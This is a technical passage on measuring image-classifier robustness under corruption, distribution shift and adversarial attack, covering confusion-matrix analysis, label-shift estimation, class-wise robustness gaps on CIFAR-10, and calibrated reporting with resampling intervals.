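The classifier labeled 24 more of the 100 buses as trucks in fog than without it. If 25 buses were newly mislabeled as trucks and one no longer was, the standard error of that increase is 4.5 percentage points. Treating the foggy and fog-free images as unrelated sets would give 5.0 points. For a natural shift, the two sets contain different images, so the tester has to use the larger figure.

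A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 off-diagonal cells. Even if a corruption had no effect, a 5% significance test on each cell could flag four or five of them, and more than 300 over 75 test conditions. A simple safeguard is to pick out the suspicious cells using half of the images and measure their rates on the other half.

### Matrices under attack

The confusion matrix for an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who want any error from those who want images from a chosen source class classified as a chosen target class. An untargeted attack produces one altered version of each image, and the tester counts the predictions as usual. For a targeted matrix, the tester attacks each image once for every wrong class. Each cell then gives the success rate of a separate attack, so a row can add up to far more than 100%.

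An untargeted attack tends to push an input into a class similar to its true one, because that is usually the easiest error to cause. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) computed both kinds of matrix for CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The untargeted attack made an adversarially trained ResNet-18 mistake animals for other animals, but almost never a vehicle for an animal. The animal and vehicle blocks in the matrix were clearer for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones.

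The same tendency appears on ImageNet. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) used one network to make altered images and kept those that also fooled another. The second network put 71% of them into one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the original image. Of the altered pictures of dogs and related animals, 84.6% were misclassified as another class in that group. The group has 130 of the 1,000 classes, so random errors would land in it about 13% of the time.

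Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack. In robust accuracy, that mistake counts as much as misreading a road sign.

However, an untargeted matrix can make a dangerous error look rare. Suppose it shows that 2% of stop signs become speed-limit signs. An attacker who wants that error could use the same changes on those 2% and search for changes that cause it on the remaining signs. With a perfect search, the targeted rate in any cell is at least as high as the untargeted rate. If a few errors would be especially harmful, the tester should run targeted attacks for those cells.

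The method of attack also affects the pattern of errors. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) ran targeted attacks on a classifier of 24 types of radio signal. PGD, which computes a separate change for each signal, reached many different targets, though some much more easily than others. Two attacks that used one change for all signals mostly pushed predictions into a couple of classes, whichever target the researchers chose. A tester who saw only the matrices from those two attacks might conclude that the classifier had an absorbing class, when the pattern depended on the attack. The caption of a matrix made from attacked signals should therefore name the attack, its budget and its target rule.

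### A changed class mix or changed error rates

Under a natural shift, accuracy can change simply because the classes occur in different proportions. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of class $i$ in the clean data and $\pi_i'$ its share in the new data. Accuracy is $\sum_i \pi_i R_{ii}$, so its change splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy}=\underbrace{\sum_i(\pi_i'-\pi_i)R_{ii}}_{\text{class mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\pi_i'(R_{ii}'-R_{ii})}_{\text{error rates}}$$

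Suppose the vehicle classifier is tested on a road where 30% of vehicles are cars, 30% vans, 30% trucks and 10% buses, and its accuracy drops from 92.4% to 85.0%. If each class kept its error rate from the clean test, accuracy on this mix would be 91.7%. The new mix therefore accounts for 0.7 points of the loss, and higher error rates account for the other 6.7.

This calculation needs labels from the new road. Without them, the tester sees only how often the classifier predicts each class. Black-box shift estimation uses the clean confusion matrix to estimate the true class mix from those frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, although epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966.

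With two classes, let $d$ be the detection rate, $a$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the unknown share of positives. The share $s$ that the classifier predicts as positive consists of detected positives and false alarms:

$$s=\pi d+(1-\pi)a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{s-a}{d-a}$$

If $d=0.9$, $a=0.2$ and the classifier predicts 38% positive, then $\pi=0.18/0.7$, or about 26%. Of 1,000 cases, 257 would be positive, and the classifier would flag 231 of those and 149 of the other 743, for a total of 380.

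With more classes, the equation becomes $s_j=\sum_i\pi_iR_{ij}$, and the tester solves for all the shares at once, which requires the matrix to be invertible. With two classes, this means $d$ must differ from $a$, because if the classifier flags positives and negatives at the same rate, the share it flags doesn't depend on their proportions. The classifier need not be accurate or calibrated. If it can't separate some classes at all, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them or using its average probabilities instead of its predictions.

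Dividing by $d-a$ magnifies any error. If the 38% comes from 1,000 cases, its standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate's standard error is 2.2 points. The latter would be about 15 points if the detection rate were 0.6 and the false-positive rate 0.5. The detection and false-positive rates are also uncertain. If all three inputs could be off by three points in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

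Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, extend this kind of calculation to many classes. They put a confidence interval around every cell of the matrix and every predicted share, then find the smallest and largest weights for each class that are consistent with all the intervals. They prove that the resulting ranges are never wider than those of an earlier method that carries intervals through the matrix inversion.

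Maximum likelihood is the main alternative, and it usually gives better estimates. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the confusion matrix loses information because it uses the classifier's probabilities only coarsely. But the paper's guarantee for maximum likelihood requires a calibrated classifier, and a tester can't assume calibration under shift.

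All these estimates assume that each class still looks the same and only the proportions have changed. In that case the confusion rates also stay the same, because a classifier's prediction depends only on the image. A flu outbreak may satisfy this assumption, because it brings more patients with the usual symptoms. Corruption breaks the assumption by changing the images within each class.

Suppose the true share in the two-class example stays at 26%, but a smeared lens lowers the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.6. The classifier now labels 30% of cases positive. A tester who still uses 0.9 in the formula gets an estimate of 15% and wrongly reports a large fall in the disease's prevalence.

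Nielen and colleagues measured a shift where this would happen. A network trained on tissue images from one hospital predicted tumor for 15.0% of the images from another, where 50.4% actually showed tumor. If it had detected 95% of tumors at the first hospital and falsely flagged 5% of tumor-free images, black-box shift estimation would put the share of tumor images at the second hospital at 11%.

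The estimate gives little sign of such a failure. There are as many equations as unknown shares, so an invertible matrix always gives an exact solution, and only an impossible value, such as a negative share, shows that something is wrong. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier, which is sensible for retraining but would hide the problem in a robustness report. They also describe a more thorough check, in which the tester reweights the labeled clean images to match the estimated mix and then compares their features with those of the new images. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the classes themselves have changed.

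*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tested six methods of estimating class shares under several kinds of shift. None worked under every kind, including those that worked when the class mix changed. If the data may be corrupted or come from a new scanner, the tester should label a sample from each class and compare that class's row of the confusion matrix with its row for clean data.

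### Presenting 1,000 classes

A matrix for ImageNet has a million cells, and most of them are empty. If a classifier gets 76% of the 50,000 validation images right, its 12,000 errors can fill at most 1.2% of the 999,000 off-diagonal cells. Smaller test sets produce even sparser matrices. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) used 5,000 images per condition for a corruption test, and reported only overall results because about five images per class were too few to report results for individual classes.

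The simplest presentation is a ranked list of confused class pairs. Each line should give the confusion rate, the count, the mean confidence, the rate on clean data and the rate in the opposite direction. However, this list favors classes whose errors are concentrated in a few pairs. In a test on CIFAR-100, *ConfusionFlow* (2019) found that a network did about equally badly on several furry animals and on three classes of people. The errors on people fell into a few large cells, while those on animals were spread over many small ones.

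A ranked list can also miss an absorbing class. If the classifier wrongly assigns one image from each of the other 999 classes to the same class, it predicts that class about 1,000 times instead of 50, yet no off-diagonal cell in the class's column exceeds one. The tester should therefore also list the classes with the highest ratio of predicted to true share.

Grouping related classes gives a view of the whole matrix. ImageNet's classes come from a dictionary in which, for example, sparrows are birds and birds are animals. For groups $A$ and $B$, the confusion rate is

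$$R_{AB}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}N_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in A}\sum_j N_{ij}}$$

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) orders the rows and columns of the confusion matrix by the class hierarchy. It omits the diagonal, whose large counts would hide the errors, and uses a logarithmic color scale to make rare confusions visible. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for manufactured ones. Errors outside these blocks often came from problems in the data.

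The same paper compared groups under two test conditions, with the images in color and with the color removed. Without color, the precision of a GoogLeNet network fell by 60% for fruits, 43% for vegetables and 67% for prepared dishes, and the network confused many of these foods with tableware and containers. Listing each pair of confused classes separately would have spread this result over dozens of lines.

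*Neo* (2021), an interactive tool, first shows the broadest groups of classes and lets the user expand any of them. Grouping hides errors between classes in the same group, so classes that would be harmful to confuse should be in different groups. For example, a mushroom classifier needs separate groups for edible and poisonous species, even if they look alike.

The tester can plot per-class accuracy alone by sorting the 1,000 classes from least to most accurate and drawing one curve per test condition. A general loss lowers the whole curve by a similar amount, while a loss limited to some classes mainly lowers the left end. With 50 images per class, chance produces much of the slope. If every class had a true accuracy of 76%, the lowest measured value would still be about 56%. Sorting also hides which class is which, so a second plot should follow individual classes as the corruption becomes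 more severe.

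## Which classes lose the most accuracy

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks are nearly always least accurate on cats and usually most accurate on automobiles. Three research groups described this unevenness in 2020 and 2021, and it has persisted in stronger networks. Later work has mostly tried to raise accuracy on the weakest class without losing much accuracy on the others.

### Cats and automobiles under attack

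Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, gave a ResNet-18 ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of each class. They attacked both versions using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the two classes with the most errors after ordinary training and the two with the fewest:

| True class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
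|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so its robust accuracy was 0% in every class. Adversarial training raised average robust accuracy to 43.6%, but only to 17.3% for cats. It also widened the accuracy gap between automobiles and cats on clean images from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

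Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. Cats did lose more clean accuracy than automobiles, 23.5 percentage points compared with 4.3. But the error rate roughly tripled for both classes, from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for automobiles, so some of the wider gap may come from a general rise in errors.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports gaps between the best and worst class on six datasets. The gap was 6 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where overall robust accuracy was above 95%. It was 40 to 50 points on four other datasets and 80 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, automobiles had the highest accuracy and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations of four kinds of adversarial training and five attacks.

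Testing with weak attacks can underestimate the accuracy gap between classes. When Tian and colleagues replaced the fast gradient sign method with PGD, one network's accuracy fell by 16.2 points on cats but only 9.6 on automobiles. They then designed a version of PGD that divides the logits by a temperature below 1, which makes the attack more effective when a network gives several classes similar probabilities. Against the network that had looked most robust under PGD, this version lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer, but only from 73.2% to 65.7% on trucks. Measured robust accuracy may therefore be most overestimated for the weakest classes.

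### Similar classes, harder classes or too little capacity

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, attribute the low accuracy of some classes to their similarity to other classes, as with cats and dogs. They measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was nearly the same for every architecture they tried (cosine similarity above 0.93), and changing the optimizer or learning-rate schedule hardly affected it. The cause is therefore more likely to be the data than a particular network.

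Tian and colleagues tested the role of neighboring classes by removing them. The attack made one network classify 200 test images of cats as dogs. After they retrained the network without dogs, it classified 119 of those images correctly under attack and misclassified the other 81. Removing a class also makes the task easier, so the test may overstate how much the dog class contributed to the errors.

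The similarity can come from the images' backgrounds. Tian and colleagues replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with plain white. Accuracy on cats rose only from 71.0% to 74.2% without an attack, but from 26.2% to 40.3% under attack. The number of attacked cat images that the network classified as dogs fell from 254 to 136.

Xu and colleagues give a different explanation, that adversarial training favors classes whose images vary less. They prove this for two normally distributed classes, and an invented one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. A narrow class is centered at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a wide class is centered at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest clean errors is at −0.34. An attacker who can move every point by 1 toward the other class in effect moves the centers to −1 and +1, so the boundary with the fewest errors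 under attack is at +0.24.

| Boundary | Narrow class, clean error | Wide class, clean error | Narrow class, attacked | Wide class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| +0.24 (robust) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The robust boundary lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0% but misclassifies more of the wide class. The theory explains only part of the CIFAR-10 results, because it predicts fewer clean errors for the easier class, whereas adversarial training raised the clean error of automobiles too.

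Clean accuracy by class doesn't show which classes are easy to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives a toy example with three classes of similar accuracy, one of which is easier to attack because it lies much closer to a decision boundary than the others.

Some researchers also blame limited capacity, meaning that the network is too small to learn every class robustly. If so, a larger network should narrow the gap between average and worst-class robust accuracy, but results in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) give little support for this. Of two networks trained with a million generated images, the smaller had an average robust accuracy of 61.0% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 33.8%, a gap of 27.2 points. The much larger one had 63.3% and 35.1%, a gap of 28.2 points. In a second pair, trained with 50 million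 generated images and tested with a Euclidean budget, the gap was 19.1 points for the smaller network and 17.9 for the larger.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy gives weak classes more weight in the training loss. After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the others by the same amount. Accuracy on cats under attack rose by about 7 points, but the average over all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes lost about 10 points on average.

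Ordinary training can also be weighted to protect one important class. In one experiment, a weight of 100 on cats raised clean accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%. A network can produce this result by labeling many other animals as cats, and those errors would appear in the "cat" column of the confusion matrix.

Xu and colleagues' method, fair robust learning, splits each class's robust error into clean errors and boundary errors. Boundary errors are images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. The method raises a class's weight when either error exceeds the average by more than a set margin. In a test on deer, extra weight on boundary errors reduced them but increased the clean errors. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a larger attack budget in training for the weak classes, up to 16/255. These are their CIFAR-10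 results, in percent:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| Class weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| Larger budgets | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| Both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

Larger budgets even raised average accuracy under attack, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Sometimes a gain in one class instead lowers accuracy on a single similar class. When Tian and colleagues weakened the robustness term for dogs, accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs.

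*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) tries to balance both the classes that errors come from and the classes they go to, which correspond to the rows and columns of a confusion matrix. Other methods train directly on the class with the highest loss at each stage. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, take a middle course called class optimal distribution adversarial training. They look for the mix of classes that gives the highest average loss, but allow it to differ from an equal mix only by a limited amount, $\eta$. If $R_k$ is the loss on class $k$ under attack, training then minimizes

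$$\text{mean}(R_k)+\sqrt{\eta\,\text{Var}(R_k)}$$

With $K$ classes, this gives class $k$ the weight

$$w_k=\frac1K\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\text{Var}(R)}}\,\bigl(R_k-\text{mean}(R)\bigr)\right]$$

Suppose three classes have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Their weights are 0.12, 0.22 and 0.66, so the class with the highest loss gets about two thirds of the weight. The formula gives the true maximum only if no weight is negative. With $\eta=0.5$, a class whose loss is more than 1.41 standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight, which would push the network to do worse on that class.

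Zhi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack:

| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| Fair robust learning | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| Balance adversarial training | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| Worst-class adversarial training | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| Class optimal distribution | 46.6% | 32.3% |

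The new method's average accuracy is 0.4 points lower than that of adversarial training and 2.9 points lower than that of TRADES. A remedy that works on one dataset can fail on another. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, balance adversarial training cut average robust accuracy from 47.3% to 24.6% and halved accuracy on the worst class.

### Penalizing the spectral norm of the confusion matrix

Class weights depend on accuracy measured during training, but Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images. Two existing weighting methods made this mismatch worse. Jin and colleagues therefore use the whole confusion matrix under attack, with its diagonal set to zero so that only errors remain.

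The spectral norm of a matrix $C$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\|C\|_2=\max_{v\ne 0}\frac{\|Cv\|}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks calls 40% of cats dogs and 40% of dogs cats, and makes no errors on trucks. With true classes in the rows, its error matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4&0\\0.4&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the vector (1, 1, 0) into (0.4, 0.4, 0) and stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 0.40. A second classifier makes the same number of errors but spreads them evenly, with 0.133 in every off-diagonal cell, and its spectral norm is 0.27. In both cases the norm equals the error rate of the worst class.

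The two quantities are not always equal. The worst-class error is the largest row sum, and it can exceed the spectral norm by a factor $\nu$ of up to $\sqrt K$. Jin and colleagues' bound has the form

$$\text{worst-class error on new attacked data}\;\le\;\nu\,\|C_{\text{train}}\|_2+\text{complexity term}$$

The proof starts from an earlier theorem that limits how far the training and true confusion matrices can differ, in spectral norm, for a classifier with random weights. It extends the theorem to a network with fixed weights by limiting how much a small change in the weights can alter the outputs. The next step allows for attacked inputs, and the last converts the spectral norm into worst-class error, which introduces $\nu$. The complexity term grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images.

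In a million random ten-class matrices, $\nu$ averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is tight, but random matrices have errors in every class. If only one of the ten classes has errors, with 10% of its examples assigned to each of the other nine, its error is 90% and the spectral norm is 0.30, so $\nu$ is 0.90/0.30 = 3.

The complexity term is a bigger problem. For a network with ten layers of 512 units, weight matrices and inputs of norm 1, a margin of 1 and 5,000 training images per class, the formula gives about 94, leaving out an unstated constant. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for such a network. It also covers only fully connected networks and Euclidean attacks, while most of the experiments use convolutional networks and attacks in the maximum norm. The theory is best read as a reason to try the penalty.

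Training can't lower the spectral norm directly, because the matrix contains counts, which don't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Jin and colleagues replace each count with the average log loss of the attacked images in that cell. They then weight each cell, such as the one for cats classified as dogs, by how much a small increase in it would raise the spectral norm. They add these weighted losses to the usual adversarial loss as a penalty.

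The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with two trained networks as starting points. AWP extends TRADES by also perturbing the network's weights during training.

| Further training | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | TRADES with AWP, average | TRADES with AWP, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 23.2% | 56.2% | 25.8% |
| Fair robust learning | 50.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% | 27.7% |
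| Fairness-aware adversarial learning | 52.5% | 35.4% | 53.9% | 37.0% |
| Spectral penalty | 53.5% | 36.3% | 54.7% | 37.0% |

The penalty raised worst-class accuracy by 13.1 points on the first network and 11.2 on the second. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 point on the first and fell by 1.5 on the second. For the worst class, the penalty beat the next best method by only 0.9 points on the first network and tied with it on the second. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from putting more emphasis on the weak classes, whichever method does it.

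The spectral norm can also fall without any class becoming more accurate. If the first example classifier labelled half of the cat and dog images it gets wrong as "truck", the norm would drop from 0.40 to 0.35, but every class would keep the same accuracy. In a driving system, mistaking a pedestrian for a road sign may be worse than mistaking one for a cyclist, so it is worth checking the confusion matrix itself after such training.

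### GF-Score: comparing classes without attacks

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compare the classes of a finished network without attacking it. Their method builds on Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, who give each image the score

$$g=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Bigl(p_{\text{true}}-\max_{k\ne\text{true}}p_k,\;0\Bigr)$$

An image with a probability of 0.80 for its true class and 0.10 for the runner-up scores 0.88, and a misclassified image scores zero. Li and colleagues average these scores over images from a generative model and present the result as a certified lower bound on the average Euclidean length of the smallest change to an image that causes an error. GF-Score averages the scores separately for each class.

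Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Automobiles had the highest in ten. These results agree with the studies that ran attacks, so the score can help testers choose which classes to attack first.

The certificate, however, does not hold for classifiers in general. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier assigns everything above 0.5 to one class and the rest to another, always correctly and with probability 1. Every input scores 1.25, but none is more than 0.5 from the boundary. Dividing any network's logits by a very small temperature creates the same problem, because it pushes the score of every correctly classified image toward 1.25 without making the image harder to attack. Li and colleagues' calibration rescaled one network's outputs and raised its score from 0.507 to 1.216.

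The formula holds for the averaged outputs of randomized smoothing if the noise on each value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide most of the picture. Neither paper scores such a classifier. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the average scores stayed below the size of the changes an attack needed, but this supports the score only for those 17 networks.

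Even a valid certificate of this kind would cover only changes measured by Euclidean distance and images like those from the generative model. Sampling error limits it further. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, Shah and colleagues' bound puts every class score within 0.069 of its true value. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images each, the same formula gives a margin of 0.41, about a third of the scale.

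Shah and colleagues also report that networks with higher scores have wider gaps between their best and worst classes. Such a gap widens whenever all class scores rise by the same percentage. Their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean, is lower for networks with higher scores. It is 0.11 to 0.14 for the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest scores and 0.19 to 0.33 for the eight with the lowest.

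### Corruption, natural shift and data augmentation

A ranking of classes by their accuracy under attack is a poor guide to which classes will do worst when fog or a cheap camera degrades the images. Benz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-56 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack was lowest on cats, but under most corruptions it was lowest on dogs, most clearly under frost and pixelation. Under Gaussian noise, the network labeled many other images as frogs, and its accuracy on frogs was strikingly high.

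Almost all the accuracy lost under a natural shift can come from one class. Nielen and colleagues' network labeled so few tissue images from a second hospital as tumor that it could have found at most 30% of the tumors there. Its overall accuracy could still have been as high as 65%.

Ordinary training choices can also lower accuracy on individual classes. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops, and usually raises average accuracy. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) found that random cropping lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's "barn spider" class from 68% to 46%. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't alter the images, also harmed some classes. Augmentation is a common way to improve corruption robustness, so testers who compare networks trained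 with and without it should also compare accuracy on each class.

### How reliable is worst-class accuracy?

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be too low. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes had a true robust accuracy of 50% and each were measured on 1,000 images, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 48%. Chance therefore explains almost none of the gap between cats and automobiles, but it could explain a difference of a point or two between methods, since the standard error for one class at 37% accuracy is 1.5 points.

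The problem is worse with more classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and if every class had a true robust accuracy of 25%, the lowest measured value would be about 14% by chance. The adversarially trained networks in Zhi and colleagues' comparison scored 1% or 2% on their worst class under AutoAttack, which is too low to be explained by chance, so their classes are uneven. But the difference between 1% and 2% is a single image. Zhi and colleagues also propose a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which compares the relative gain in worst-class accuracy with the relative loss in average accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it is 1 for ordinary adversarial training and 2.81 for their method, almost entirely because of that one image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Jin and colleagues' improvement in worst-class accuracy from 0% to 4% is two images.

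Worst-class accuracy also varies with training. For plain adversarial training of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues report 47.4% average and 12.9% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, while Zhi and colleagues report 47.0% and 18.8%. The averages are close, but the worst-class figures differ by 5.9 points, which is more than either group's new method leads its closest rival by. The two groups used slightly different networks and training schedules. Repeated training runs would show how much of such a difference is due to chance. When there are many classes, averaging over the weakest tenth of them would make the measure steadier.

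Some apparent errors also come from the labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) rechecked the ImageNet classes harmed by augmentation, using annotations that allow several correct labels per image. Most of these classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one picture, or differed only in fine details. The new labels explained many of the reported losses, but not all. Augmenting some classes differently from others recovered part of the lost accuracy.

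Ambiguity is a weaker objection for CIFAR-10's cats. Xu and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified 88.7% of the clean cat images, so wrong or unclear labels can directly explain at most a small part of the 83% error rate under attack. They may contribute indirectly, because an attacker can more easily change the classification of a picture that could pass for either a cat or a dog.

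## Combining accuracy, calibration and class errors in one report

A tester can put accuracy, calibration and class errors in one table with a column for each test condition. The columns are comparable only if the tester treats every condition the same way, which is easiest to ensure by settling the details before seeing any results.

### The procedure

The tester first lists each corruption with its severity, each source of shifted data, and each attack with its budget, goal and stopping rule. The list should also include the measures, the number of confidence groups for ECE, and any pair of classes that would be especially harmful to confuse.

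Carlini and colleagues suggest some basic checks for attacks. An attack should succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget, and accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the budget is very large. Doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate. If an attack fails these checks, the confidences measured under it are as unreliable as the robust accuracy.

The developer then fits any recalibration once, on clean labeled images that are in neither the training nor the test data, and keeps it fixed for every condition. TS 4213, an international technical specification for measuring classifiers (ISO/IEC, 2022), similarly bars developers from using information from the test set to adjust a model's hyperparameters, because this usually makes the results look too good. It also requires that models being compared be tested on the same data.

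The report should give calibration before and after recalibration. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, fitted temperatures on a fifth of the test images and measured ECE on the rest. The networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling were almost uncorrelated. Comparing one network's raw ECE with another's recalibrated ECE is therefore close to meaningless.

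The remaining steps are to save every image's class probabilities under every condition, compute the same measures from each set, and add intervals.

### Intervals by resampling images

Resampling gives an interval for almost any measure without a special formula. Suppose the test set has 900 photographs. The tester draws 900 from them at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recomputes the measure on this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

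The tester should resample whole photographs rather than single predictions, keeping each photograph's results under all the corruptions and attacks together. This makes comparisons between conditions more precise. Suppose fog causes 150 new errors and corrects 10 old ones, which lowers accuracy by 15.6 points. The interval for this loss is about ±2.6 points if the tester keeps each photograph's clean and foggy results together, and ±3.3 points if they are resampled separately. If several photographs show the same vehicle or patient, the tester should resample vehicles or patients instead.

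Simple resampling gives misleading ECEs because a resampled set contains the chance variation of the original test set plus the variation from the new draw. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the resampled ECEs are on average about 1.4 times the measured ECE, which is itself too high. It is better to compare the measured ECE with the noise floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would show on the same images. Worst-class accuracy has a similar problem, because a different class can come out lowest in each new draw.

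These intervals account only for variation from the choice of test images, not for differences between training runs or between attacks that start from different random points.

### A sample table

The following table continues the invented test of a vehicle classifier on 900 photographs and adds an attack. The confidences are those after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate clean images. They take only the values 0.60, 0.80 and 0.98, to keep the example simple. The Brier score is the simple version, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

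| | Clean | Fog | Blur | Noise | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.924 ± 0.017 | 0.769 ± 0.028 | 0.863 ± 0.022 | 0.747 ± 0.028 | 0.400 ± 0.032 |
| Mean confidence | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.766 | 0.836 |
| Signed gap | −0.008 ± 0.016 | +0.098 ± 0.026 | +0.036 ± 0.022 | +0.019 ± 0.026 | +0.436 ± 0.034 |
| ECE (noise floor) | 0.022 (0.011) | 0.098 (0.014) | 0.044 (0.012) | 0.019 (0.016) | 0.436 (0.015) |
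| Brier score | 0.056 | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.160 | 0.464 |
| Mean confidence on errors | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.9 | 76% | 56% | 69% | 28% | 44% |
| Error rate at threshold 0.9 | 0.9% | 12% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Worst class | Van, truck: 90% | Van, bus: 68% | Van: 64% | Truck: 72% | Van: 18% |
| Most confused pair | Three pairs at 5% | Bus as truck: 29% | Van as car: 30% | Truck as van, bus as truck: 12% | Van as car: 56% |

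Fog and noise reduce accuracy by similar amounts, but they need different responses. Under noise, the classifier's confidence falls almost as far as its accuracy. A confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects most of the images, and only 2% of the remaining answers are wrong. In fog, confidence hardly falls, so the same threshold accepts twice as many images, and 12% of those answers are wrong. The classifier also has a lower Brier score under noise than in fog, even though its accuracy is lower.

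Under blur, most of the additional errors are vans that the classifier calls cars, and the errors have a higher mean confidence than those in fog, even though blur looks mild by accuracy and signed gap. Under attack, wrong predictions have a higher mean confidence than right ones (0.85 against 0.82). Applying the threshold therefore raises the error rate from 60% to 65%, and an attack designed to pass the threshold could raise it further.

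### Mistakes that reverse the conclusion

**Averaging over severities.** Suppose classifier P has a signed gap of +0.05 at each of three severities of fog, while Q has gaps of −0.12, 0 and +0.12. Q's average gap is zero, so it appears better calibrated than P, but it is worse at two of the three severities. Pooling the images before computing ECE can hide the same fault. If predictions at a confidence of 0.8 are right 90% of the time in light fog and 70% in heavy fog, an equal mix looks perfectly calibrated. The report should give each severity its own column and put any average after the separate results.

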